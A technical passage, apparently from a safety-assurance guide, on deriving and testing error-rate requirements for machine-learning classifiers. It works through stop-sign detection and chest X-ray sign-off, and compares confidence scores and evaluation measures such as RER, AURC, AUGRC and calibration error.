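
The BSI guide of January 2025, which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to traffic signs, also derives the classifier's permitted error rate from the harm. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles but gives no figure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and suggests basing the number on a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car is expected to meet in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. For example, if the developer tolerated one missed sign in 10,000 miles and the car met 200 signs in every 1,000 miles, it could miss one sign in 2,000, or 0.05%.

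The camera shows each sign in many frames, so this probability has to become a requirement on frames. The system architect decides how many detections the car needs per sign, based on the frame rate and on how the decision software works. The car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The network must correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres.
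- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

He does not show the calculation behind the 95% or the 80 metres. The requirement on false detections is there because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, and the requirement on position is there because a car on a motorway might otherwise brake for a sign that applies only to an exit.

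The wording on false detections has two possible meanings. It could cap the confidence score, allowing the network to report a sign that isn't there if the score is 0.99 or lower. A developer could then meet the requirement by rescaling all scores to stay below 0.99, even if the network reported a false sign in every frame. Or the 99% could be the rate at which the network must correctly report no sign, which limits false detections to fewer than 1% of frames without a sign. Paterson and colleagues word the requirement as a probability of "less than 1% in each frame", so Hawkins almost certainly meant the second.

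Even then, a rate just below 1% allows about 18 false detections a minute at 30 frames a second, so the car would have to ignore isolated detections. The limit also covers false detections at any score, so it would not show how many exceed the threshold at which the car acts.

Hawkins then combines all three requirements into a single requirement that the network's mean average precision be at least 0.90. To compute average precision, a developer ranks all detections by confidence score and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are right, and recall is the share of real signs found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision is usually the mean of that figure over several classes. A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough.

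A requirement on mean average precision no longer limits confident errors, because average precision depends on the order of the scores but not on their size. Suppose the car acts on detections that score at least 0.95, and every false detection scores below 0.80, so none is a confident error. If a retrained network ranked the same detections in the same order but scored them all above 0.96, every false detection would become a confident error, and the mean average precision would not change.

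The combined figure does not guarantee the original requirements either. A network that finds signs in 91% of frames, with perfect boxes and no false detections, has an average precision of 0.91. It passes, but fails the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. The rate of false detections per frame also cannot be calculated from the combined figure, because precision depends only on the numbers of correct and false detections, not on how many empty frames the network processed.

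Hawkins says the developer must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three requirements, but the check he describes covers only position. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, but they also use 0.90. A further requirement extends this threshold to specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs. In the guide's verification example, the chosen network stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, which is useful evidence of robustness but not of a low RER.

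### Frames that fail together

The 95% requirement limits the average number of missed frames, but a car overlooks a stop sign when it misses many frames of the same sign. Suppose that the car fails to stop if the network misses five particular frames in a row. With a 5% miss rate per frame, the probability is

$$0.05^5 \approx 0.0000003$$

if the frames are independent, and 5% if they always fail together. The tolerated rate in the example above was 0.05% per sign. Independent frames would meet it with a wide margin, and frames that fail together would exceed it a hundredfold, even though both networks detect the sign in 95% of frames.

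A network that is wrong about one video frame will often be wrong about the next, because successive frames are nearly identical. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image. Its failure probability is therefore the share of images it encounters in use that it gets wrong.

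Bad conditions also last longer than a single frame. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) added rain, haze, dirt and other defects to series of traffic-sign images, keeping most of them constant throughout a series. They caution that methods for combining uncertainties often assume wrong results are independent, which they usually are not. Because the researchers chose to keep the defects constant, their data do not measure how strongly errors on real roads depend on one another. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) also calls the independence assumption unrealistic for detectors that update frequently.

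Real networks probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose a network never detects 1% of signs, perhaps because they are badly faded, and misses the rest in a random 4% of frames. It still detects signs in just over 95% of frames, but the car will miss about one sign in 100.

Requiring more consecutive misses before the car fails does not help with those signs. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At a 5% miss rate, 14 independent misses would have a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-19}$. A safety case should not use such a figure, because one persistent cause of failure would make the misses dependent and the figure meaningless.

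Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs on the ground. Pilots also look out for the signs, so a lost warning counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. The safety analysis allocates $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to signs missed by the network, which Pai halves to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per sign because an average flight passes two signs. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign after a set number of detections. With a threshold of six detections, the network could miss about 12% of images if misses were independent, but only 0.02%, a limit 600 times lower, if all 12 images always failed together.

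A developer therefore has to state how errors in single frames relate to the harmful sequence. *The missing link* (2021) requires an explicit "linking expression" for this and allows a different expression for different conditions, since the relationship may change.

The requirement can also apply directly to sequences of frames. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the network should not miss an object in more than one in five frames, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. If this applies to every five consecutive frames, it allows a miss rate of up to 20% but never two misses in a row. It therefore allows a higher average miss rate than the stop-sign requirement but is much stricter about consecutive misses.

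They require detection at 50 metres so that a car travelling at 60 km/h can stop comfortably. At their stated braking rate of 20 km/h per second, the car would stop in about 25 metres. They do not explain the other 25 metres, which may be a sensible margin for delays, but an assessor would need to know the reason for them.

The simplest solution for an RER limit is to treat each encounter with a sign as one input and count an error when the car's final conclusion about the sign is wrong. This avoids any assumption about whether frames are independent, but an hour of driving yields far fewer inputs. How a car should combine frames while driving is a separate design question.

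### A calculation for X-rays

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and wants a classifier to sign off the clearly normal ones without a radiologist. The harmful event is a missed critical finding, such as a collapsed lung, on an X-ray that the classifier signed off. The hospital tolerates one such miss per 10,000 X-rays taken, and the classifier signs off 20% of all X-rays.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
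|---|---|---|
| Permitted errors a year | 100,000 ÷ 10,000 | 10 |
| X-rays signed off | 20% of 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Maximum RER | 10 ÷ 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Maximum selective risk | 10 ÷ 20,000 | 0.05% |

In this case $h$ is 1, because every such error is the harmful event. If the hospital instead defined the harm as late treatment, and half of the missed findings were discovered in time, it could permit 20 errors. It would need good evidence for that fraction, since the estimate doubles the limit.

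The two percentages describe the same 10 errors, but they are not interchangeable as requirements. If a later version signed off 40% of X-rays, an RER limit of 0.01% would still permit 10 errors, while a selective risk limit of 0.05% would permit 20. The hospital set its tolerance per X-ray taken, so the limit should be on RER. Selective risk matters to a patient who has received an automatic all-clear, because it measures how likely that all-clear is to be wrong.

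How strict an RER of 0.01% is depends on how common critical findings are. That rate allows 10 errors per 100,000 X-rays. If 2% of the X-rays show a critical finding, the classifier signs off one in 200 of those patients. If only 0.1% do, it signs off one in ten. A screening programme for healthy people could therefore meet the limit with a classifier that is bad at finding disease, so the hospital should also limit the share of critical X-rays that the classifier signs off.

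### Limits by type of confusion

Rare classes cause the same problem on the road. Classifier A from the earlier example made 30 confident errors on 10,000 inputs, an RER of 0.3%. Suppose 200 of those inputs showed pedestrians. The RER would be the same whether the classifier mistook 30 pedestrians for static objects, which is 15% of all pedestrians, or mistook 30 static objects for pedestrians, which would make the car slow down for lamp posts.

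The developer can tell these two cases apart by calculating a separate rate for each type of confusion:

$$\text{RER}_{a \to b} = \frac{\text{certain predictions of } b \text{ when the truth is } a}{N}$$

These rates add up to the total RER. Each has its own $h$, so each gets its own limit. If a collision resulted from one in 100 cases where a pedestrian was mistaken for a static object, and from one in 10,000 cases where a static object was mistaken for a pedestrian, then allowing each error an equal share of the tolerated harm would make the second limit 100 times looser.

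Paterson and colleagues give similar examples for traffic signs, such as confusing 30 mph with 60 mph signs or mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign. Reading 30 as 60 is more dangerous than the reverse because it makes the car speed through a town, rather than mostly inconveniencing the drivers behind. Werling and colleagues likewise write separate requirements for failing to brake and for braking unnecessarily. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) applies the idea while the car is driving, by assigning a penalty to each possible misreading of a sign and selecting the label with the lowest risk, which may not be the most probable one.

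The BSI example has 43 classes of signs and therefore 1,806 possible confusions, so setting a separate limit for each would be unmanageable. Many confusions have the same effect on the car, so a developer could group them by consequence, for example "drives too fast", "fails to give way" and "brakes without need", and set one limit for each group. Keeping the number of groups small also helps because each group needs enough test examples to support its limit.

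### A model requirement

The following requirement is based on the X-ray calculation and assumes that 2% of the X-rays show a critical finding. The limit for non-critical findings is an added illustration.

> The classifier assigns each X-ray to one of three classes: normal, non-critical finding or critical finding. It signs off an X-ray only if it predicts "normal" with a confidence score at or above the threshold, which the developer shall record for each software version before the acceptance test. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. The following limits apply to standing chest X-rays of adults from the hospital's listed machines. Signed-off X-rays with a critical finding shall make up at most 0.01% of all cases submitted, and the classifier shall sign off at most 0.5% of the X-rays that show a critical finding. Signed-off X-rays with a non-critical finding shall make up at most 0.1%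 of all cases submitted. The classifier shall correctly sign off at least 19% of all cases submitted (minimum RAR). The developer shall demonstrate each limit at a 95% statistical confidence level, on representative X-rays not used to train the classifier or choose the threshold.

The requirement calls for a recorded threshold but doesn't set its value, in line with the advice of Bloomfield and colleagues against writing a fixed score into a specification. The minimum RAR is slightly below the planned 20% to leave some margin. A test with exactly 10 missed critical findings in 100,000 X-rays would not meet the statistical confidence level, because the true rate could easily be higher than 0.01%.

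The classifier needs no limit here on how often it wrongly labels healthy patients as critical, because a radiologist sees their X-rays anyway. These errors do make the minimum RAR harder to meet.

A version for a car would replace the list of machines with road types, speeds, weather and light, and would define one input as one encounter with one object. It would also have to set a limit for objects that the detector never reports.

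## Measuring remaining error across thresholds

A requirement such as "RER at most 0.5% and RAR at least 85%" does not set the confidence threshold, so the developer measures both rates at every threshold and looks for one that meets both limits. This method judges confidence scores by their effect on the system. Developers can't check the scores directly because, as *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) points out, the true uncertainty of a prediction is unknown.

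### The curve of RAR against RER

The measurement needs labelled inputs that represent the conditions of use and that the developer did not use to train the network or choose its settings. It has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every test input and record the predicted class, the confidence score and the true class.
2. Sort the predictions from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list. At each new score, set the threshold to that score and count the correct and the wrong predictions so far. Dividing the two counts by the number of all test inputs gives RAR and RER.
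4. Plot RAR against RER, with one point per threshold.

At the bottom of the list every prediction is certain, so the curve ends at the classifier's ordinary error rate and accuracy.

On this plot, a maximum RER is a vertical line and a minimum RAR is a horizontal one. The classifier can meet both limits if its curve has a point to the left of the first line and above the second. Otherwise, no threshold meets both limits, and the developer needs a better network or a better score. On photographs in ten classes, Henne and colleagues could reduce RER from almost 12% to 2%, but RAR fell to 75%. They could not have met a specification requiring an RER of 2% and an RAR of 85%.

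Henne and colleagues used thresholds from 0 to 0.995 in steps of 0.005. This is simple, but it cannot separate predictions that score above 0.995, and a network may score most of its predictions that high. On German traffic signs, the softmax curve stopped at a higher RER than the curves for the other methods, and the threshold spacing may be part of the reason. Using every score that occurs in the test as a threshold avoids the problem.

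Predictions with the same score have to be counted together, because no threshold can separate them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes earlier software that counted them one at a time, which added random noise to the curve, especially at scores of 0 and 1. Some of these ties come from rounding, since a computer may store a score very close to 1 as exactly 1. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) avoided this rounding for some of their networks by calculating the score from the difference between the two logits.

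### Coverage and selective risk

In terms of the four outcomes, coverage and selective risk are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_{CC} + n_{CI}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{n_{CI}}{n_{CC} + n_{CI}}$$

Multiplying the two cancels the number of certain predictions and leaves $n_{CI}/N$, so

$$\text{RER} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}.$$

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call this product the generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Their definition also allows errors of different sizes, but generalized risk equals RER when every error counts as 1.

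RER is the probability that the next input will produce a confident error. It is calculated over all inputs, including those the classifier rejects, so it measures how often the whole system makes confident errors. Selective risk is the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the classifier has accepted it.

Researchers more often publish selective risk. *ShiftGuard* (2026), for example, reports it at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Readers can convert selective risk to RER by multiplying it by coverage, so a selective risk of 1% at 80% coverage is an RER of 0.8%.

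The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer tries two thresholds on the same 10,000 inputs.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Certain predictions | 8,000 | 500 |
| Confident errors | 40 | 10 |
| Coverage | 80% | 5% |
| RER | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Selective risk | 0.5% | 2% |

The higher threshold removes 30 of the 40 confident errors, so RER falls to a quarter of its earlier value. But an automatic result is now four times as likely to be wrong.

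Raising the threshold can never increase RER, but it can increase selective risk, because the denominator of selective risk shrinks too. Selective risk rises whenever the predictions that drop out have a lower error rate than the certain predictions had before. In the example, 30 of the 7,500 predictions that dropped out were wrong, which is 0.4%, compared with 0.5% of the original 8,000.

The example also shows that the RER can be low even when the confidence score is poor. Suppose the classifier makes 300 errors on the 10,000 inputs, an error rate of 3%. If the developer ignored the scores and accepted 500 predictions at random, about 15 would be wrong, which is an RER of 0.15%. Using the scores lowers the RER only slightly further, to 0.1%. Almost all of the drop from 3% therefore comes from acting on just 5% of the inputs. To compare two scores fairly, a developer should compare their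 RER at the same coverage.

### AURC and AUGRC

Researchers who compare many confidence scores often want one number for all thresholds together. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a curve that plots selective risk against coverage. If $R_k$ is the selective risk among the $k$ most confident of $N$ predictions, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k.$$

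A lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended AURC as a primary measure partly because the curve shows coverage, which determines how many inputs need expensive handling elsewhere. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), AURC estimates the expected selective risk if coverage is picked uniformly at random.

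Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalized risk. The result, AUGRC, is the average RER over all coverages. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and for errors that all count as 1 it depends on only two things:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

Here acc is accuracy, and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's comparison.

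For a classifier with an accuracy of 97% and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.93, the formula gives

$$0.07 \times 0.97 \times 0.03 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.03^2 \approx 0.0025,$$

so its RER averages about 0.25% over all coverages. Random scores would give 1.5%, and scores that put every correct prediction above every wrong one would give 0.045%.

Because of this formula, AUGRC adds no information beyond $\text{AUROC}_f$ when two scores come from the same classifier and so share one accuracy. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease prediction, confirmed the formula on its own results to within $10^{-5}$ and therefore did not present AUGRC as independent support.

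### Whether the most confident errors deserve extra weight

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few very confident errors. If the single most confident prediction is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one input, and the error still raises it at every larger coverage. For 10,000 predictions, one error adds the following amounts to each measure, in units of 1/10,000:

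| Position of the error, from most confident | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The weight in AUGRC falls linearly down the list. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) derives a logarithmic weight for AURC. This weight rises steeply near the top of the list.

As a result, one classifier can be more accurate than another and have a higher $\text{AUROC}_f$, yet still have a worse AURC. Traub and colleagues found such a case on the photographs in ten classes. The more accurate classifier made 446 errors, and four errors made with very high confidence caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 27%.

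Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets, which included wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The ranking under each measure was stable across 500 resampled test sets, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the differences between confidence scores are tiny, however. On photographs of house numbers, nine of the 13 had an AUGRC between 0.338% and 0.347%.

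One could answer that safety requires this extra weight, because no fallback catches a very confident error. Herzog and colleagues take this position. They considered AUGRC for their malware classifiers but chose a version of AURC because they wanted to emphasise high-confidence errors. Their version subtracts the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors. They report that the two measures ranked their methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is consistent with the benchmark, because the top three can still differ at that correlation.

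The safety argument is weaker than it looks, because a confident error does harm when its score exceeds the threshold, no matter by how much. AURC counts an error at position 1 more than twice as heavily as one at position 100. But any system that acts on at least 1% of its inputs makes both errors, and they add equally to its RER.

Suppose classifiers P and Q each make two errors, P at positions 1 and 9,999 and Q at positions 4,999 and 5,001. Q's AURC is about seven times better, and their AUGRC is the same. At 80% coverage, however, P makes one confident error and Q makes two. At 40% coverage, P makes one and Q makes none. A developer can't choose between them using either area, because which classifier is better depends on the coverage at which the system will run.

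One remedy is to leave low coverages out of the average. In *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) argue that very low coverages are of no practical interest, and they compute the area only over coverages at or above the classifier's accuracy. On a large collection of web photographs, one network had an excess area (AURC minus its lowest possible value) of 0.025 over all coverages, while three others had 0.041 to 0.043. Over the restricted range, all four had between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so almost all of the first network's lead came from coverages below about 83%.

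Their range would be wrong for the hospital in the earlier example, which wants to sign off only 20% of its X-rays. The errors that matter there are among the most confident fifth, and a measure that starts at 83% coverage would not include performance at 20%. For applications where some coverages are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC, which lets the developer choose the range. But even a partial area is an average, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can do well at coverages of 50% to 70%, do badly at 80%, and still have a good area. A developer can use an area to shortlist scores, but acceptance should depend on RER and RAR at the threshold the system will use.

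Traub and colleagues also point out that some very confident errors are not real errors. In their example, the images were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Wrong labels also inflate RER. If the limit is 0.01%, ten wrong labels among 100,000 X-rays could be enough to reach it. An expert should therefore recheck the label of every confident error. Rechecking only these labels can only lower the measured RER, so the expert should also recheck a random sample of the confident predictions that matched their labels, since the network and the label may both be wrong.

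### Good calibration with a high RER

Developers often report calibration error instead of any of these rates. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence score, takes the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A low ECE means the scores are close to the observed accuracy, but wrong predictions can still score as high as correct ones.

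Herzog and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, a classifier that gives every prediction a score equal to its overall accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 97% of the time show how misleading ECE can then be:

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Score of correct predictions | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Score of wrong predictions | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0% | about 31% |
| Best result with RAR above zero | RER 3%, RAR 97% | RER 0%, RAR 97% |

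Any threshold accepts either all of C's predictions or none of them, even though C is perfectly calibrated. For D, which is badly calibrated, a threshold of 0.60 removes every confident error without removing any correct predictions.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can also make too many confident errors for its intended use. If it gives a score of 0.99 to 9,000 of 10,000 inputs, about 90 of those will be wrong, so its RER at that threshold is at least about 0.9%, nearly double a limit of 0.5%.

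Improving calibration does not necessarily reduce RER either. If the developer rescales all scores without changing their order, ECE can fall sharply while the curve of RAR against RER stays the same. Only the threshold at each point changes. Ao and colleagues compared a network trained in the standard way with four versions trained by methods meant to improve calibration. All four had a lower ECE but a worse AURC. With one method, ECE fell from 3.8% to 1.9% while AURC rose from 0.129 to 0.135. Three of the four were also slightly less accurate, which explains part of the change, but the fourth was more accurate and its AURC still got worse. Conversely, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains that averaging the outputs of several models may worsen ECE but suppress confident errors that only one of them makes.

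Calibration is still useful for estimating errors when labels are scarce. If 8,000 high-confidence predictions have an average score of 0.995 and their scores are well calibrated, about 40 should be wrong. This estimate depends on calibration among high-confidence predictions under current conditions, which an ECE averaged over all predictions in an old test does not establish.

### Results by class and by severity

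A single curve for the whole test can hide a dangerous level of error in one class, so the test report should give results for each true class at the chosen threshold. The classifier with 8,000 certain predictions and 40 confident errors might have the following results.

| True class | Inputs | Certain | Confident errors | Coverage | Confident errors ÷ inputs | Confident errors ÷ certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
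| Static object | 6,000 | 5,100 | 12 | 85% | 0.2% | 0.24% |
| Vehicle | 3,800 | 2,850 | 19 | 75% | 0.5% | 0.67% |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 50 | 9 | 25% | 4.5% | 18% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 40 | 80% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The overall RER of 0.4% would satisfy a limit of 0.5%, but the classifier is confidently wrong about 4.5% of pedestrians, over 20 times the rate for static objects. It is also uncertain about three quarters of the pedestrians. The report should include counts as well as percentages, because nine errors among 200 pedestrians are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

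The denominator also matters within a class. *Not Just How Much, But Where* defines a "critical error rate" as the share of accepted inputs from critical classes that the classifier gets wrong. For pedestrians, this is the 18% in the last column. The measure would be useless in the X-ray example because the hospital's classifier acts only on predictions of "normal". Every critical X-ray it signs off is therefore an error, and the rate is 100% whether it signs off one or a thousand. The hospital's requirement avoids this by dividing by all critical X-rays, not just those signed off.

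Results by true class still do not show what the classifier mistook each input for. Of the nine pedestrians, it might have labelled seven as static objects and two as vehicles. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that measures calculated only from the ranked sequence of right and wrong predictions cannot distinguish one kind of error from another, because the sequence stays the same when a more harmful error and a less harmful one swap places. This applies to RER and AUGRC as well as AURC.

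For example, one classifier might mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post at position 100 and a lamp post for a tree at position 9,000, while another makes the same two errors with the positions swapped. At 80% coverage, each makes one confident error, but only the first classifier's error endangers someone. The report should therefore also count confident errors by consequence, using the same groups as the requirement, and plot each group's rate at every threshold.

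A developer could instead weight each error by its severity and report one weighted rate, which the definition of generalized risk allows. This rate can help in choosing between candidate networks, but it is unsuitable as the only acceptance limit. If overlooking a pedestrian counts 100 times as much as braking for a lamp post, a new version could overlook one more pedestrian, brake for 100 fewer lamp posts, and still have the same weighted rate.

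## Choosing a confidence score that separates errors from correct predictions

The better a confidence score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, the lower a developer can push RER without losing too much RAR. The maximum softmax score takes almost no computation, and researchers have proposed many replacements that need more computing, more training or both. Averaging several networks has performed well in every test against the other scores described here. Most other replacements do better than softmax on some datasets and worse on others.

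### Scores from one pass through the network

The maximum softmax score needs one forward pass, meaning one run of an input through all the network's layers. The system has to make this pass anyway to get a prediction.

Several other scores use the same outputs. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, uses all the class probabilities and is highest when they are equal, so a low value means high confidence. DOCTOR, another method, uses the sum of the squared probabilities. With few classes, these variants hardly differ. In *ShiftGuard*, the rank correlation between maximum softmax and entropy on a ten-class image test rounded to 1.000, so the two scores ranked the predictions in almost the same order.

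Numerical precision can matter more than the choice of formula. At the usual 32 bits, very high softmax scores often round to exactly 1, so they tie. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a 2022 preprint, Jaeger and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center found that 82% of scores rounded to 1 when a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, classified photographs into ten classes. Using 64 bits for the same network raised the probability that a correct prediction outscored a wrong one from 86% to 95%. A comparison at 32 bits would have made softmax look much worse than it is.

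### Averaging several predictions

Monte Carlo dropout gets several different predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input many times with different units switched off, and averages the softmax outputs. If the prediction changes from run to run, the average score falls.

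Each sample requires one forward pass. Henne and colleagues got good results with 10 to 20 samples and slightly better ones with 100. If the dropout layers all come late in the network, the system can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture. The developer trains each on the full dataset from different random starting weights and averages their softmax outputs. Averaging can bring one network's confident mistake below the confidence threshold only if another network gives the wrong class a lower score. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and three networks give an image of a pedestrian "static object" scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30. The average is 0.75, so the prediction counts as uncertain and the fallback runs. If the third network had also given 0.98, the average would be 0.977 and the mistake would be a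 confident error.

An ensemble of five networks needs five passes and enough memory for all five, although suitable hardware can run the passes in parallel. Henne and colleagues found that five networks worked well, seven worked slightly better, and adding more did not help.

### Scores that the network learns in training

Learned confidence, which DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018, adds a second output to the network, a number $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the procedure mixes the true answer into the prediction, and a lower $c$ means a bigger hint:

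$$p'_k = c\,p_k + (1-c)\,y_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the softmax value of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The training loss rewards a good prediction after the hint but charges for the hint:

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p'_k \; - \; \lambda \log c$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a low $c$. Without this penalty, training could drive the loss to zero by setting $c$ to 0 and copying the true answer every time.

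Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.1. With no hint ($c = 1$), the loss is 2.30. Lowering $c$ to 0.37 raises the adjusted probability to 0.67 and reduces the total loss, including the penalty for the hint, to 0.90. If the network had given the true class 0.9, the loss without a hint would be 0.11, and lowering $c$ to 0.5 would raise it to 0.40. Training therefore lowers $c$ on inputs that the network tends to get wrong. In use, the system has no true answer to mix in and uses $c$ as the confidence score. This takes one pass through the network, but the developer has to retrain the network and find a good value for $\lambda$.

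Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax with an activation that gives each class an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more. With $K$ classes, the predicted probabilities are

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1).$$

For three classes, evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 28/30, or 0.93. Evidence of 0, 0 and 0 gives each class one third, and so does evidence of 27, 27 and 27. But $S$ is 3 when there is no evidence for any class and 84 when there is strong evidence for all of them, so the network's output distinguishes these two inputs, which a softmax output of one third for each class can't do.

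The version of the loss that worked best for its inventors is

$$L = \sum_k \left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right].$$

The first term penalises wrong probabilities, and the second penalises low total evidence. This method also needs only one pass and a retrained network.

### Separate error detectors

A developer can instead leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to recognise its mistakes. The second model's output is then the confidence score, so an error counts as confident if the second model fails to flag it, whatever softmax value the classifier gave.

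In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) trained a monitor to reject images, because a softmax threshold can't catch an error that scores above it. They ran the classifier on labelled images it had not trained on and computed its loss on each, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the true class. They labelled images with a loss above a limit "reject" and trained the monitor to predict these labels from the image. A wrong prediction always has a loss above 0.69, because the true class can't have a probability above one half if another class scores higher. A limit just under 0.69 should therefore work best, but the monitor did not learn properly from it. For traffic signs they used 0.005, which marks every image whose true class gets less than 99.5%, including many that the classifier gets right.

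| | RER | RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, no rejection | 9.52% | 90.48% |
| Traffic signs, monitor | 2.11% | 53.21% |
| Traffic signs, softmax threshold of 0.8 | 2.29% | 82.87% |
| Clothing, no rejection | 11.96% | 88.04% |
| Clothing, monitor | 2.08% | 60.83% |
| Clothing, softmax threshold of 0.9 | 1.94% | 68.98% |

The monitor caught errors with high softmax scores, as intended, but it let through about as many errors in total as the softmax threshold and rejected far more correct predictions. On traffic signs, it sent 45% of images to the fallback, compared with 15% for softmax, and it rejected three of the 43 sign classes completely. Softmax was the better choice on both datasets for a requirement on RER and RAR. The classifiers were also weak, and Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that others have reached error rates below 1% on the same signs with an improved version of the network.

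A detector that corrects the softmax score has done better than one that does not use it. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, gave each training prediction a target of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to the difference between that target and the maximum softmax score. If the maximum softmax score is 0.97 and the estimated difference is −0.30, the corrected score is 0.67. Far from the training examples, the estimated difference is close to zero, so the softmax score barely changes.

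On one measure of how well a confidence score singles out errors, this method was significantly better than softmax on 87 of 125 public datasets and significantly worse on none. The gains on image networks were smaller. For one network classifying photographs into ten classes, the measure rose from 47.1% with softmax to 49.9%. ConfidNet, an earlier detector that predicts the softmax value of the true class, scored 45.8%, below softmax.

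Detectors are trained on the classifier's mistakes, which become scarcer as the classifier improves. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes about 300 errors on 10,000 held-out images, but one with 99.9% accuracy makes about ten. Qiu and Miikkulainen say that their method cannot be used if the classifier makes no errors on the available data. The held-out images also can't be reused in the acceptance test, because the detector has already learned from their labels.

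### The 2020 benchmark

Henne and colleagues tested softmax, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 samples, ensembles of seven networks, learned confidence and evidential learning on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. Most results came from a small six-layer network.

Ensembles performed best on all three datasets. On digits, they reduced RER from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with little loss of RAR. Dropout could reduce RER further, but it also lowered RAR by almost four percentage points. The photographs were much harder, and cutting RER from almost 12% to 2% lowered RAR to 75%. Learned confidence was a strong second on the photographs, and evidential learning was nearly as good as dropout. On traffic signs, learned confidence, dropout and softmax performed similarly.

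Henne and colleagues had not expected softmax to do so well and attributed its result to the small network. With VGG16, a deeper network, softmax scores on the photographs were much less useful for reducing RER.

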